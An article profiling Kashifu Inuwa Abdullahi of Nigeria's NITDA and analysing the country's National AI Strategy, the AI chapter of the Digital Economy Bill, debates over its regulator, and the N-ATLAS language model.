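# Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi on Nigeria's national AI strategy and regulation

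## Abdullahi, his agency and the National AI Strategy

Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi (born 1980) is a Nigerian computer scientist and the Director-General of the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), the federal body that carries out Nigeria's information technology policy and regulates under the NITDA Act 2007. The Nigerian press often calls him Inuwa. He has run the agency since August 2019 and still held the post in September 2026. That month, he urged world leaders to take a more inclusive approach to artificial intelligence (AI), as Ajasa (2026) reported in *UNGA 81*.

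The job puts him close to almost everything the federal government does about AI. NITDA houses the state's AI research centre and helps to carry out the National AI Strategy, the government's main policy document on AI. The pending National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill (the Digital Economy Bill) would give the agency legal powers over AI systems. But Bosun Tijani, the Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy, sets the policy. Abdullahi sometimes represents him at public events, and news reports of those events tend to attribute the minister's message to Abdullahi.

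### From network engineer to Director-General

Abdullahi comes from Hadejia in Jigawa State, in northern Nigeria, and has a degree in computer science from Abubakar Tafawa Balewa University in Bauchi. In 2006 he started work as a network engineer at Galaxy Backbone, the federal agency that supplies shared network infrastructure to ministries and other public bodies. He moved to the Central Bank of Nigeria in 2014 as a technology architect, and to NITDA in 2017 as technical assistant to Isa Pantami, then its Director-General. When President Muhammadu Buhari made Pantami a minister in August 2019, he appointed Abdullahi to succeed him as Director-General.

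Buhari renewed Abdullahi's appointment in February 2023, a few months before leaving office, and his successor, Bola Tinubu, kept Abdullahi on in October. News reports therefore correctly give both months for his reappointment. Some October headlines used "reappointed" and others "retained"; "retained" fits better because Buhari had already renewed the appointment.

NITDA began work in 2001, and the 2007 Act gave it a statutory basis. The Act requires it to create a framework for planning, standardising, coordinating and regulating information technology in Nigeria, and to issue guidelines for that purpose. The Act has no provision on AI, so NITDA's authority covers AI systems only as information technology.

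Abdullahi's agency, NITDA, has the most control over AI that the government buys. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) describes guidelines of February 2025 that require federal institutions to get NITDA's approval before they procure an AI-enabled system worth ₦10 million or more. The agency can therefore veto these purchases, but not those of private companies, for which other regulators have more specific rules. The Data Protection Act 2023, for instance, gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, and the Central Bank has adopted standards that require financial firms to have their anti-money-laundering models independently validated every year.

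The minister is a politician who sits in the Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet, and is responsible for policy across the whole sector. The Director-General runs one agency under that ministry and turns the ministry's policy into guidelines, programmes and grants. The strategy divides responsibility in the same way. OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, lists the ministry as the responsible organisation and NITDA as "a key implementing body".

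### The national AI centre

Nigeria had a public AI centre well before it had an AI strategy. The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), in Abuja, dates from November 2020, according to Buza and Taha. Pantami was the minister at the time, and Abdullahi had led the centre's parent agency for a little over a year. It is hard to say how much of the idea was Pantami's and how much was Abdullahi's. The Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), the first draft of the strategy, credits the centre to the first version of NITDA's Strategic Roadmap and Action Plan. But Abdullahi launched that plan in 2021, when the centre already existed. Perhaps the plan was in use before its launch.

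The centre's remit covers AI, robotics and drones, connected devices and other new technologies. It is supposed to do research and help founders start companies and create jobs. In *Towards A Rights-Respecting Artificial Intelligence Policy for Nigeria*, Effoduh (2023) called Nigeria the first country in the region to set up such a national centre, and thought this was one reason to count it among Africa's AI champions.

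NCAIR's own results are harder to identify than the wider developments in Nigerian AI. The clearest example is the Nigeria Artificial Intelligence Research Scheme, which has given grants to 45 researchers and start-ups, though the draft strategy credits the ministry for it. NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026) lists many more achievements, including more than 120 active AI start-ups, over $1.85 billion in AI-related investment commitments and a rise of 31 places, to 72nd, in an international index of governments' readiness for AI. Data centres, which companies build for commercial reasons, account for more than $1.6 billion of those commitments. The named projects include a $22 million site from the American company Equinix and the first phase of a $235 million one from the telecoms operator MTN.

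To its credit, the compilation says in its preface that it does not mean to suggest the strategy caused the developments it lists, and Tijani writes in his foreword that not every activity "can or should be attributed directly to the Strategy document itself". The preface describes NCAIR as an "institutional anchor" that gave continuity and legitimacy, and credits much of the coordination and execution to the Nigeria AI Collective, a network funded by the philanthropic organisation Luminate. That seems a fair description of a small public centre, but it means the large totals are poor evidence of what Abdullahi's agency has achieved.

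### How the strategy came about

The government had already attempted a strategy before Tijani took over the ministry in 2023. The privacy lawyer Olumide Babalola, in *The Draft National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, recalls an effort in 2021, and in 2022 there was a call to develop a National AI Policy. Under Tijani, the ministry started again with a white paper that announced a worldwide search for leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent to help write a national strategy.

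About 120 experts then met from 15 to 18 April 2024 for a workshop that the ministry organised. A photograph that Techeconomy published shows Abdullahi standing beside the minister. Tijani released a draft for comment on 3 August 2024, and consultation continued until January 2025. *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (Ozibo, 2025) reported an April 2025 event in Lagos as the launch. The ministry published the later version only on 19 September 2025, as a "living document", according to Digital Policy Alert's entry *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence*. A report that Nigeria "launched" its AI strategy could therefore refer to the release of the draft, the Lagos event or the publication of the later version.

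Abdullahi seems to have had only a small part in writing the strategy. NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (September 2025) credits Tijani with the conceptualisation and Olubunmi Ajala, NCAIR's director, with the modelling. Its list of contributors has 151 entries, including three NITDA staff and seven from the Chinese technology company Huawei, but not Abdullahi. Ajala works within Abdullahi's organisation, and a chief executive can shape a document without being named in it, but it is safer to treat Abdullahi as the strategy's executor and advocate than as its author.

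### What the strategy contains

The ministry's draft sets out a vision for 2024–2028 of Nigeria as "a global leader in harnessing the transformative power of AI". Its three broad objectives are economic growth and competitiveness, social development and inclusion, and technological advancement and leadership. It groups its practical proposals under five pillars.

- **Infrastructure.** The government would set up national centres for high-performance computing, offer tax breaks to investors, and build computing clusters that draw less than half of their power from the public grid.
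- **Ecosystem.** Here the draft has accelerators for start-ups, centres of excellence, partnerships with foreign research institutions, and incentives for foreign AI experts to work in Nigeria.
- **Adoption.** Agriculture, health care, finance and other sectors would each get a plan for using AI. A research fund and a programme to open up government data belong here as well.
- **Responsible and ethical AI.** An AI Ethics Expert Group, with members from universities, industry, government and civil society, would guide a set of national principles, and assessors would check projects against an ethics framework before deployment.
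- **Governance.** The main proposal is an "independent body" to oversee the national principles, enforce ethical standards, settle disputes and review how organisations use AI. A national framework for managing AI risk would sit beside it.

The last pillar matters most for Abdullahi. The strategy calls for an independent regulator, while the Digital Economy Bill would give powers over AI to NITDA, an agency that answers to a minister and also promotes the industry. It may be possible to reconcile the two, but the draft doesn't explain how.

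The draft openly acknowledges the country's weaknesses. It cites Nigeria's rank of 61st out of 62 countries in one global AI index and puts spending on research and development at about 0.2% of national income, against a world average of 2.2%. It also lists the government's "implementation capabilities/track record" among the limitations. But the implementation plan consists only of four headings (governance structure, milestones, monitoring, and funding), and there is no budget. The risk table rates a funding shortfall as moderately likely and high in impact, and the proposed remedies are to seek more money, put cost-effective projects first and look into partnerships with business.

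Babalola objected instead that a document meant for everyone's use should make its purpose clear in the introduction, and that the draft diminished privacy and data protection. The second charge is a little harsh, since the draft covers the Data Protection Act's rules on collecting no more data than necessary and on correcting or erasing it. But the drafting does not inspire much confidence, since it dates Nigeria's "updated data protection legislation" to 2024 and then, in the next sentence, gives the Act's correct year, 2023.

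### What changed by September 2025

The strategy's main contents changed little between the draft and the September text. The period moved by a year, to 2025–2029. The September text kept the vision, the three objectives, the five pillars, the ethics group and the independent regulator. It also kept the draft's most ambitious targets, which are to equip at least 70% of Nigerians aged 16 to 35 in the workforce with AI skills and to cut unemployment by five percentage points. By a simple count, the draft has 12 numbered objectives with 32 initiatives under them. By the Lagos event in April 2025 the figures were 12 and 34, and Buza and Taha also count 34 initiatives in the published version. Web sources in the later part of the September text's reference list still carry an access date of 13 June 2024, so the evidence behind the strategy seems not to have been updated for fifteen months, a long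 time in AI.

The OECD entry records a mechanism for monitoring implementation, an improvement on the draft, which had only a heading for it. The entry says that an evaluation is planned but has not yet happened, and it gives no budget figure. Funding remains the weak point in outside assessments. Balogun reports in the newspaper *BusinessDay* that *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* found Nigeria's implementation impressive but its committed financing lacking. Some of the money is public, including ₦12 billion for digital-economy research clusters, and foreign donors and companies supply much of the rest. NCAIR's compilation lists ₦3 billion from Google's charitable arm, $1.5 million from Luminate for the AI Collective and a $48 million pledge from the European Union.

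### "Strategy first, technology second"

Abdullahi gave his fullest account of the strategy in an on-stage interview at GITEX Global 2025, a technology fair in Dubai. According to Nwabuokei's report on NITDA's own website, he named responsibility, ethics, inclusivity, sustainability and collaboration as five guiding principles and called them "our compass". He then correctly described the three objectives and the five pillars, and summed up his approach to AI as "strategy first, technology second".

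The five principles come from the strategy's vision sentence, which speaks of "responsible, ethical, and inclusive innovation" that fosters sustainable development through collaboration. The August 2024 draft lists ten principles, and some of those missing from Abdullahi's version would bind the government more tightly. They include risk management, data ethics (which covers consent and privacy), and transparency and accountability, which includes holding institutions responsible for how they use AI. Sustainability and collaboration are easy to endorse, but an official cannot be held to "collaboration" as he can to a duty of disclosure. It would be unfair to read much into the omissions, though, because anyone would shorten a list of ten in a stage interview.

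In April 2026 he told a workshop on technical standards in Abuja that Nigeria was moving from policy to implementation. Digital Times Nigeria's *FG Pushes Digital Sovereignty Agenda As Nigeria Moves To Regulate AI* (2026) and Tech and Biz both report that he was standing in for Tijani, so the statement is at least as much the ministry's position as his own. Much of this implementation would be further policymaking. According to Tech and Biz, the next phase would consist of guidelines and regulatory frameworks, along with work to classify government data so that developers can train AI systems on clean datasets.

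A month earlier, the strategy was apparently not yet in force. Emenike (2026), in *Tijani*, reported on 26 March that it was ready for rollout and that "final approval" from the National Assembly, Nigeria's parliament, would follow within weeks. Tijani himself is quoted as saying only that the strategy is "no longer a draft; it is a fully developed strategy", which had been true since September. The mention of parliamentary approval probably comes from confusing the strategy with legislation. A ministry can adopt a strategy by itself, and this one is non-binding, as Buza and Taha confirmed in August 2026. Parliament would have to pass any law that created a regulator or placed duties on companies, and in August 2026 Nigeria had no AI law, only several competing bills.

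Abdullahi was right that the strategy was finished and that some work under it had begun. The government had awarded research grants and announced N-ATLAS, a language model for Nigerian languages. In March 2025, NITDA had also adopted a plan to bring AI into its own offices within 18 months, by September 2026. The plan aimed to halve document processing time and get 80% of staff to use AI tools. But the independent regulator was still only a proposal in August 2026, and the ethics group was still something the government "aims to establish".

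### One ministry or the presidency

The technology lawyer Timi Olagunju blames this sort of delay on which part of government handles AI policy. "AI cannot be driven by one ministry or an enthusiastic minister," he said in TechCabal's October 2025 article *Why Nigeria's AI future depends on politics, not just policy*. He pointed to the United States, where the science and technology policy office is part of the White House, and to China, where he thinks political consensus came before technical success. In his view, Nigeria's tax reform and energy transition also gained momentum once they had offices under the president. He warned that each new administration "restarts from scratch" without a standing national council that includes universities, civil society and the diaspora.

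The government's answer is a National AI Trust. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy announced approval* entry records that on 4 February 2025 the ministry announced the Trust's approval by the Federal Executive Council, which the president chairs. OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* (2025) entry lists its members as ten AI experts and two ministers, Tijani and the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, and its mandate as raising money, providing oversight and guiding AI development. On paper, the Trust has cabinet backing and involves more than one ministry. But cabinet approval had evidently not been enough to get it working by June 2026, sixteen months later, when Tijani led a two-day meeting in Britain where participants discussed "how to design the Trust", according to the host, Warwick Business School.

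The strategy's history also supports Olagunju's argument, since a new process replaced the efforts of 2021 and 2022 as soon as a new minister arrived. Abdullahi and his agency are a partial exception. He has served two presidents and NCAIR has outlasted the government that founded it, so NITDA has provided some of the continuity that Olagunju wants from a national council. But it cannot provide the authority, because a Director-General cannot commit another ministry's budget or make parliament take up a bill, and the strategy needs both.

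## How and when he thinks AI should be regulated

Abdullahi has set out his view of regulation piecemeal, in speeches and interviews. The Digital Economy Bill, which parliament has yet to pass, would put much of it into law. He thinks a regulator must understand a technology before making rules for it, and should write those rules with the people who build and use it. He also thinks regulation should come early, and that it works by influencing behaviour as well as by command. Acting early seems at first to conflict with waiting until the regulator understands AI.

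### Traffic lights and early rules

At the Global AI Summit in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, Abdullahi argued for understanding AI before regulating it. "You cannot regulate what you don't know," he said, according to an undated report in the newspaper Leadership. He compared regulation to installing a traffic light: "you need to understand the traffic patterns before putting the traffic light". According to the same report, he also encouraged governments to use "armchair theory" when they write laws. This is presumably a mistake for the opposite, since he argued against that approach in the rest of the speech.

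If officials lack this knowledge, they have to get it from people who have it, so he wants government to "co-create" the rules. In Riyadh he meant this to include people outside the industry. He worried that a few technical people would build AI systems with a technical mindset, although courts and employers would use them to make decisions about everybody else. He wanted governments to look at technology as citizens do, and not just as buyers or investors. In October 2025, at an event at the State House in Abuja, he named his partners as "innovators, industry leaders, and the global community" (Akintaro, 2025, *AI strategy*). The policies were still supposed to protect citizens, but he did not list citizens as partners in making them. One sentence in a speech is little evidence that he changed his mind. But who takes part matters, because companies that help write a rule have an interest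 in a weak one, or in one that their smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

In early 2026, APA News quoted him as saying that regulation is "not just about giving commands" but about influencing "market, economic and societal behaviour so people can build AI for good". NITDA's control over government purchases may be an example of what he means. A company that hopes to sell AI systems to ministries has a reason to meet the agency's standards, even where no law requires it.

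He argued for early rules in a January 2026 interview with Bloomberg. According to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria plans to introduce AI regulations*, he said firm safeguards would let regulators spot risks early and stop a harmful system before its use spreads. But he also told APA News that "you cannot be ahead of innovation".

The two statements are compatible if "early" means early in Nigeria's adoption of AI rather than in the technology's development. Nigeria imports most of the AI it uses, so its regulator can learn from what has gone wrong elsewhere. But NITDA can't learn from Europe's experience how a credit-scoring system treats a Nigerian market trader whose income changes every week. It needs evidence from Nigeria for that, and the bill would have to provide a way to collect it.

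### The risks he names

Most of the dangers Abdullahi talks about are social. In Riyadh he mentioned systems that make decisions in criminal justice, recruitment and profiling. He also complained that people now obey the rules of technology more than those of their own country, because they have to accept a product's terms before using it. He was also concerned about online safety, including children's. In the Bloomberg interview he spoke of bad actors misusing AI.

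NITDA as a body has emphasised crime more. *FG seeks national cybersecurity architecture to tackle AI threats* (Nnamani, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NITDA called for minimum security standards for public and private organisations because cybercriminals were using AI to manipulate people and generate fakes.

None of these remarks addresses the risk that people could lose control of very capable AI systems. Nigeria has acknowledged this risk in principle. Buza and Taha note that it joined the Seoul declaration of May 2024, which commits signatories to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI that evades human oversight. Abdullahi's remarks don't show that he dismisses the danger, since the regulator of a country that mostly imports AI has obvious reasons to start with fraud and discrimination. But he can't be counted among the officials who have taken a public position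 on it.

### What the Digital Economy Bill would require

The AI rules are in chapter five of the Nigerian National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025*. They apply to "artificial intelligence agents", which here means people and organisations, not autonomous software. The term covers anyone, in Nigeria or abroad, who develops, deploys, sells or operates an AI system for use in Nigeria. It includes public institutions, so NITDA would have to regulate its own use of AI.

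Section 63 sets out principles for everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI. A system must be fair, explainable, safe and under meaningful human oversight. A specific person or organisation must be accountable for it, and people must be able to contest its decisions and obtain redress. NITDA could change or add to these principles by regulation, without going back to parliament.

Section 64 adds more practical duties for AI agents. They would have to:

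- manage risks and assess impacts in proportion to the danger that the system poses;
- tell users and affected people what the system does and where its limits are;
- look for discriminatory outcomes, including indirect bias, and reduce them;
- keep records that would allow an outsider to audit the system;
- publish the name and contact details of whoever is responsible for it;
- allow a human to intervene where the system could seriously affect people's rights.

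Under the section, firms are also to meet these duties in a way that fits the system's risk and stage of development, and their own "technical and economic capacity". A two-person start-up would therefore not need the same paperwork as a bank.

NITDA would enforce all this. It could demand documents, carry out inspections, accredit independent auditors and require audits or impact assessments. It could also suspend activities involving AI systems that pose "imminent or serious risks". The chapter doesn't require NITDA to hear from the company before ordering a suspension. That is odd, because a company that merely loses its place in a regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for testing new products under limited rules) would get written reasons and an opportunity to respond.

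### Who decides what counts as high-risk

Press reports and legal analysis differ on how the bill classifies AI systems. ITWeb Africa reported that the bill treats finance, public administration, surveillance and automated decision-making as high-risk uses and would require developers of such systems to submit annual impact assessments. In *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Adaramola wrote that the bill leaves the classification to NITDA.

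The 2025 text supports Adaramola. Section 65 allows NITDA, with the minister's approval, to classify AI systems by regulation, but it doesn't list high-risk uses. It gives eight factors to consider, including the system's purpose, the likelihood and severity of harm, whether the effects can be reversed, how autonomous the system is, and whether it affects vulnerable groups. Section 69 provides for an annual report, but the minister would publish it, on NITDA's recommendation, to review compliance and the effects of AI across sectors. Developers would have to assess impacts, and NITDA could order an assessment, but the text sets no yearly deadline.

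A later version of the bill may include fixed categories. In July 2026 Senator Shuaib Salisu, who sponsors the bill and chairs the Senate's technology committee, said that it sorts AI systems into "about four or five" categories with different requirements for deployment. ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) also quotes him as describing a 78-page document, whereas the 2025 text has 58 pages, and as saying that parliament had to amend the bill again in 2026.

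### How large the fines could be

Section 68 caps the fine at "the higher of" ₦10 million and 2% of a company's gross revenue from Nigeria in the previous financial year. The maximum is therefore ₦10 million for companies with up to ₦500 million in such revenue, and 2% of that revenue for companies above that. Reports usually give both amounts without explaining which applies.

A start-up with annual revenue of ₦40 million could be fined ₦10 million, a quarter of its revenue, because 2% of its revenue is only ₦800,000 and the higher figure applies. A foreign company that earns ₦100 billion in Nigeria could be fined ₦2 billion (about $1.5 million at the exchange rate Adaramola uses), but that is only 2% of its Nigerian revenue. A foreign developer that offers Nigerians a free chatbot and earns nothing in the country would risk a fine of at most ₦10 million (about $7,300), which is unlikely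 to influence its behaviour.

These are maximums, and NITDA could impose much smaller fines. It could also order a company to compensate people it harmed or to account for the profits it made from a violation, and courts could award damages separately. For a large company, those orders might well cost more than the fine.

### Learning from the sandbox

The sandbox is the part of the bill closest to Abdullahi's idea of studying how AI is used. NITDA could exempt a company from some rules for a fixed period, as long as the company met basic obligations on safety, data protection, consumer rights and national security. The company would report regularly on performance, incidents and complaints. When the period ended, it would have to comply fully, apply for whatever authorisation the law requires, or stop. NITDA would then have to use what it learned when reviewing Nigeria's AI rules.

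Together with section 65, this is a fairly good way to reconcile understanding AI first with regulating it early. Parliament would grant the powers now, and NITDA would write the detailed rules later, once it had seen how the systems behave.

One problem with this approach is that the bill gives priority in the sandbox to applicants such as Nigerian start-ups, smaller firms and projects for underserved groups. That is sensible as industrial policy, but NITDA would learn most about small local products and would have to use its audit powers to find out about the foreign systems and bank software that affect far more Nigerians. Another problem is that the duties in sections 63 and 64 don't depend on any classification. Unless the government delayed their start, companies would have to judge for themselves which precautions were proportionate until NITDA issued its rules. Industry representatives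 have welcomed the sandbox but asked for clear timelines and operating rules, according to Africa Briefing's *Nigeria set to pass sweeping AI rules*. The 2025 text leaves both to NITDA.

The bill is weaker on his principle of co-creation. Under section 81, NITDA "may" publish a draft regulation and invite comments before adopting it, so it could skip this step. Abdullahi may intend to consult every time, but his successors would be free not to. Changing "may" to "shall" would make consultation mandatory.

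### A law that is always weeks away

The bill passed its first reading in both chambers in July 2024, and the Senate gave it a second reading on 8 July 2025 (News Express, *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance*, 2025). Its supporters have since repeatedly predicted that it would soon become law. At a public hearing in November 2025, the chairmen of the two responsible committees promised both chambers would pass it that week (allAfrica, *Nigeria Set to Lead Africa in Digital Economy, E-Governance*, 2025). Later that month, Salisu said the president would sign it before the end of the year (Ogunnaike, *Digital economy bill to become law before 2026*, 2025). Abdullahi then expected passage in March 2026. In July, Salisu said the bill was in its third reading and would become law "in the next few weeks".

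By early December 2026 there was still no report that parliament had passed the bill. Abdullahi does not control the parliamentary timetable, and his forecast was no worse than the senator's. But the delay weakens his case. In January 2026 he called the rules early, and they become less so with every month that companies keep deploying AI without them.

NITDA's AI Code of Practice was still a draft at the end of October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026). It is separate from the older code for online platforms that Abdullahi presented in Riyadh. NITDA can probably adopt the AI code under its existing power to issue guidelines, but it would need the new law to enforce it with fines and suspensions. A code would suit Abdullahi's idea of regulation as influence, because companies could try out its requirements before they become binding.

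### Too early or too late

Anda Usman, who runs the data company Datum Africa, thinks Nigeria is moving too fast. "When you regulate too early and overdo it", he said, "you become a consumer of other people's technology rather than a producer." Alex Tsado, the founder of Alliance4AI, agreed that Nigeria was about to "regulate innovation before enabling it". TechCabal's *Nigeria's AI bill puts control first, but at what cost to innovation?* quotes both men but doesn't give the bill's full name.

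The article's description fits a House bill by Sada Soli much better than the Digital Economy Bill, which was almost certainly not the bill being criticised. The article describes compulsory licences, an AI Council and a new agency, and criticises the bill for containing no support for start-ups. The Digital Economy Bill has no council and no general licence for AI, relies on an existing agency, and offers grants, tax relief and a sandbox. Under Soli's bill, a National Artificial Intelligence Council would have to approve AI systems before anyone could deploy them, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria's AI bill proposes mandatory registration and licensing for developers and users* (2025). That bill had its first reading in November 2023, and Adaramola's account suggests that parliament had merged it with several others by December 2024, almost a year before the criticism appeared.

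Part of the criticism applies to Abdullahi's bill anyway. Google or Meta already have staff who prepare risk assessments and audit files, and a Nigerian start-up usually doesn't. Section 64 reduces this disadvantage by taking a firm's capacity into account, but the ₦10 million ceiling is hardest on the smallest companies. NITDA's rule-making power is also so broad that it might later be able to introduce registration or licensing. Tsado would exempt academic and pre-commercial local projects and regulate large foreign models strictly. The bill has no such exemption, although NITDA could come close by putting these projects in the lowest risk class.

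Other critics think the rules are overdue. In allAfrica's *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026), Godwin Agaba Ochube argued that the Data Protection Act governs what happens to data, "not what complex AI systems do with it", and largely fails to cover biased and discriminatory outcomes. He is right that Nigeria has no binding AI statute, but he understates the existing rules. A directive under the Act, in effect since September 2025, requires impact assessments for profiling and automated decisions. According to Buza and Taha, it also directs organisations to test AI tools before deployment, monitor them afterwards and abandon those whose risks they can't adequately reduce. The directive does not cover AI systems that cause harm without processing personal data.

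Adetokunbo Abiola, writing in October 2026, gave examples of the harm. Scammers cloned the voice of the influencer Martins Vincent Otse to advertise a fake scheme for earning money online. A bank's fraud-detection system froze the account of Angela Olusola, a mother of three, for two to three days, and she could not buy food or restock her business. Abiola's main complaint is that banks don't have to audit such systems against local fraud patterns before using them.

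Abdullahi's bill would help in some of these cases. Olusola would have a stronger claim to human review and could seek compensation. The most useful clause for the Otse scam is in section 12, outside the AI chapter. Under it, a platform would lose its legal protection if NITDA notified it of unlawful material and the platform failed to remove it quickly. But the 2025 text does not require an audit before launch. NITDA could demand one, or require it by regulation for high-risk systems, but Abiola's complaint would still apply after the bill passed until the agency did so.

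Usman and Abiola disagree less than they seem to. Usman objects to approval requirements that would stop small developers from building anything, and Abiola objects to banks using unaudited software on poor customers. A regulator could meet both objections by checking banks closely and leaving small developers mostly alone, as risk-based regulation is supposed to do. Whether NITDA would do this depends on rules it hasn't written.

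### Promoter and regulator

The objection to NITDA itself is harder to answer. The strategy called for an independent body, but section 66 of the bill would have NITDA both regulate AI companies and help them get their products to market. NITDA's risk classes would need the minister's approval, and it would have to follow any general policy directives the minister gave it. A minister who wanted to attract investment could therefore legally press for lenient rules.

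Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, found that Nigerian lawyers had limited confidence in their country's institutions to regulate AI. The evidence is modest, because it comes from 27 answers to an online questionnaire sent to a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers in 2024, and a later discussion with seven others. The lawyers were judging institutions in general, before the 2025 text of the bill existed. NITDA's own analysis, which Abiola cites, also gives reason to doubt the government's capacity, since it found that more than 56% of government IT projects failed to meet expectations.

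The best argument for NITDA is that it already exists, has technical staff and could start work sooner than a new body. Usman lists "excessive government agencies" among Nigeria's past mistakes. Idowu (2026) reports in *NITDA calls for unified regulatory framework to boost tech Investment in Africa* that NITDA argued in September 2026 that AI, cloud services and data centres now overlap so much that regulating each separately is inadequate. The agency was calling for common African rules, but the same reasoning favours a single lead regulator in Nigeria.

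Some legislators would prefer a new institution. The Nigerian Senate's *Senate order paper Tuesday 25th February 2025* (2025) lists the first reading of Senator Jimoh Ibrahim's bill for a National AI Commission, which would be a standalone regulator. In the House, one bill would create a National AI Regulatory Authority, and another, by Ahmed Munir, would set general rules for developing and deploying AI. If parliament passed the Digital Economy Bill and one of the bills for a new regulator without reconciling them, companies could have to answer to two AI regulators. A separate commission's independence would depend on who appoints its members and who funds it, but it would not have to promote the industry it regulates unless parliament gave it that task too.

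In June 2026 Tijani described his National AI Trust as the world's first institution of its kind (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*). The trust is unlikely to settle the question of regulation, because the minister sits on it and it has to raise money for AI as well as provide oversight.

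## Home-grown AI and Africa's part in international rules

A Nigerian law can govern how companies use AI in Nigeria, but it cannot change the data a foreign model has already learned from. Abdullahi argues that most models learn from data gathered outside Africa, which often biases them against local dialects, cultures and groups. When a model has such a bias, "we cannot just patch it", he told a Lagos conference by video in February 2026 (Aimuengheuwa, 2026, *InnovateAI Conference*). He wants Nigeria to retrain models on representative local data and to have the computing power to do it.

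Similarly, he argues that if Africans have no part in writing international rules, the rules will fit the problems of the countries that do.

### Sovereignty without self-sufficiency

Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to control the data, computing and software on which it depends. Abdullahi stresses control. In an undated speech about cloud computing (computing power and storage rented over the internet), he called the cloud the oxygen of modern life and asked "who controls that oxygen?" ITPulse reports that he described Africa's 0.6% share of the world's data-centre capacity as a "sovereignty gap". The continent has nearly 20% of the world's people.

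Abdullahi's economic argument is that Africa sells its data cheaply and buys it back as expensive products. "Compute power is now a primary factor of production", he said in Cape Town in October 2025, according to ITREALMS's *Transforming Africa* (2025). Nigerians know this pattern from oil, because the country exported crude and imported petrol for decades.

BusinessDay reports that in the cloud speech, Abdullahi distinguished sovereignty from isolation and said that "no single country in Africa" could manage alone. He proposed that African countries pool their resources in a shared cloud, according to Leadership. In February 2026 he also asked the big foreign cloud companies to help build infrastructure in Nigeria.

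He also does not want all Nigerian data to stay in Nigeria. In Nairobi in September 2026, he said that local-storage requirements would mostly cover sensitive material such as financial, health and intelligence records. Organisations could keep those on local machines and use foreign clouds for the rest, as he explained in allAfrica's *Nigeria Links Data Sovereignty, Ai to Fresh Digital Infrastructure Investment* (2026). Local storage does not guarantee local control, since an American company that owns a server in Lagos still runs the machine.

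### From announcement to N-ATLAS

The government's main attempt at home-grown AI is a language model that Tijani announced on 19 April 2024, the day after the strategy workshop in Abuja. Nairametrics (2024) reported that the government had "launched" the model, but it was first released 17 months later. The public partners were NITDA and NCAIR, and the private partners were Awarri, a Lagos start-up founded in 2019, and DataDotOrg, which CoinGeek describes as an initiative of Mastercard and the Rockefeller Foundation.

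The plan covered Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Ibibio, Nigerian Pidgin and accented English, according to People of Color in Tech's *Meet The Small Startup Behind Nigeria's Multilingual AI Model* (2024). When Tijani released N-ATLAS in New York in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, Ibibio and Pidgin were missing. Pidgin has about 80 million speakers, more than any of the three Nigerian languages included, according to Ogun (2026), *Sometin Beta Pass Notin*. Its omission may matter less than that number suggests, because Pidgin derives from English and most models can more or less follow it, an advantage Ibibio speakers don't have.

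N-ATLAS consists of one large language model for text and four models that transcribe speech. According to the text model's documentation, Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM*, Awarri fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a model from the American company Meta, by training it further on a smaller set of examples. It used about 318,000 examples in English and 200,000 in each of the other three languages. The speech models are built on OpenAI's Whisper Small, according to Open Source For You (2025).

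Weeks before the release, Tijani had said he believed "the only way for Nigeria would be to have our own foundational model". N-ATLAS is not a foundational model and is much closer to what Abdullahi had recommended that May, when he argued that Africa should build models for local problems rather than try to match OpenAI and Google in computing power, as TechCabal (2025) reported. Limited funding probably decided the approach. The project had $3.5 million in seed funding from UN agencies, Meta, Google, Microsoft and others, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria pushes indigenous languages into AI with homegrown LLM* (2025), and Tijani admitted that he did not know where millions more would come from.

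Awarri collected thousands of voice samples through a platform called LangEasy, many of them from fellows of Three Million Technical Talent (3MTT), the federal programme to train technology workers. For the text model, it combined public datasets with material generated from Nigerian news sites. It also used Google Translate and OpenAI's models to translate examples, including some into Yoruba, even though the model was meant to make up for foreign systems' poor Yoruba. People checked the translations.

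### Who made it, and who may use it

Different press reports credit N-ATLAS to the ministry, NITDA, NCAIR or Awarri. According to its documentation, the ministry started the project and leads its oversight with NCAIR's help, while Awarri is the models' "technical maintainer and custodian". NCAIR's account on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts the files. NITDA appears in the acknowledgements and is listed with Awarri as a co-author in the suggested citation. Abdullahi can fairly call N-ATLAS a project of his agency, but there is little sign that he shaped it personally.

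Tijani called the model open source, but its licence covers only projects with up to 1,000 active users in any 30 days. Larger projects need a commercial licence from Awarri and the ministry. Open-source licences normally have no such limit. The model is built on Meta's Llama 3, whose licence requires a separate agreement only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

### How well it works

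Awarri's own raters gave the text model an average of 4.21 out of 5 in English, 3.98 in Hausa, 3.87 in Igbo and 2.69 in Yoruba. Oddly, on 140 Hausa ratings, the model got a perfect 5.00 for usefulness but 1.11 for bias and fairness, the lowest score on the card. If a low score there means more bias, as it seems to, the model did worst on the problem that Abdullahi wants local training to solve.

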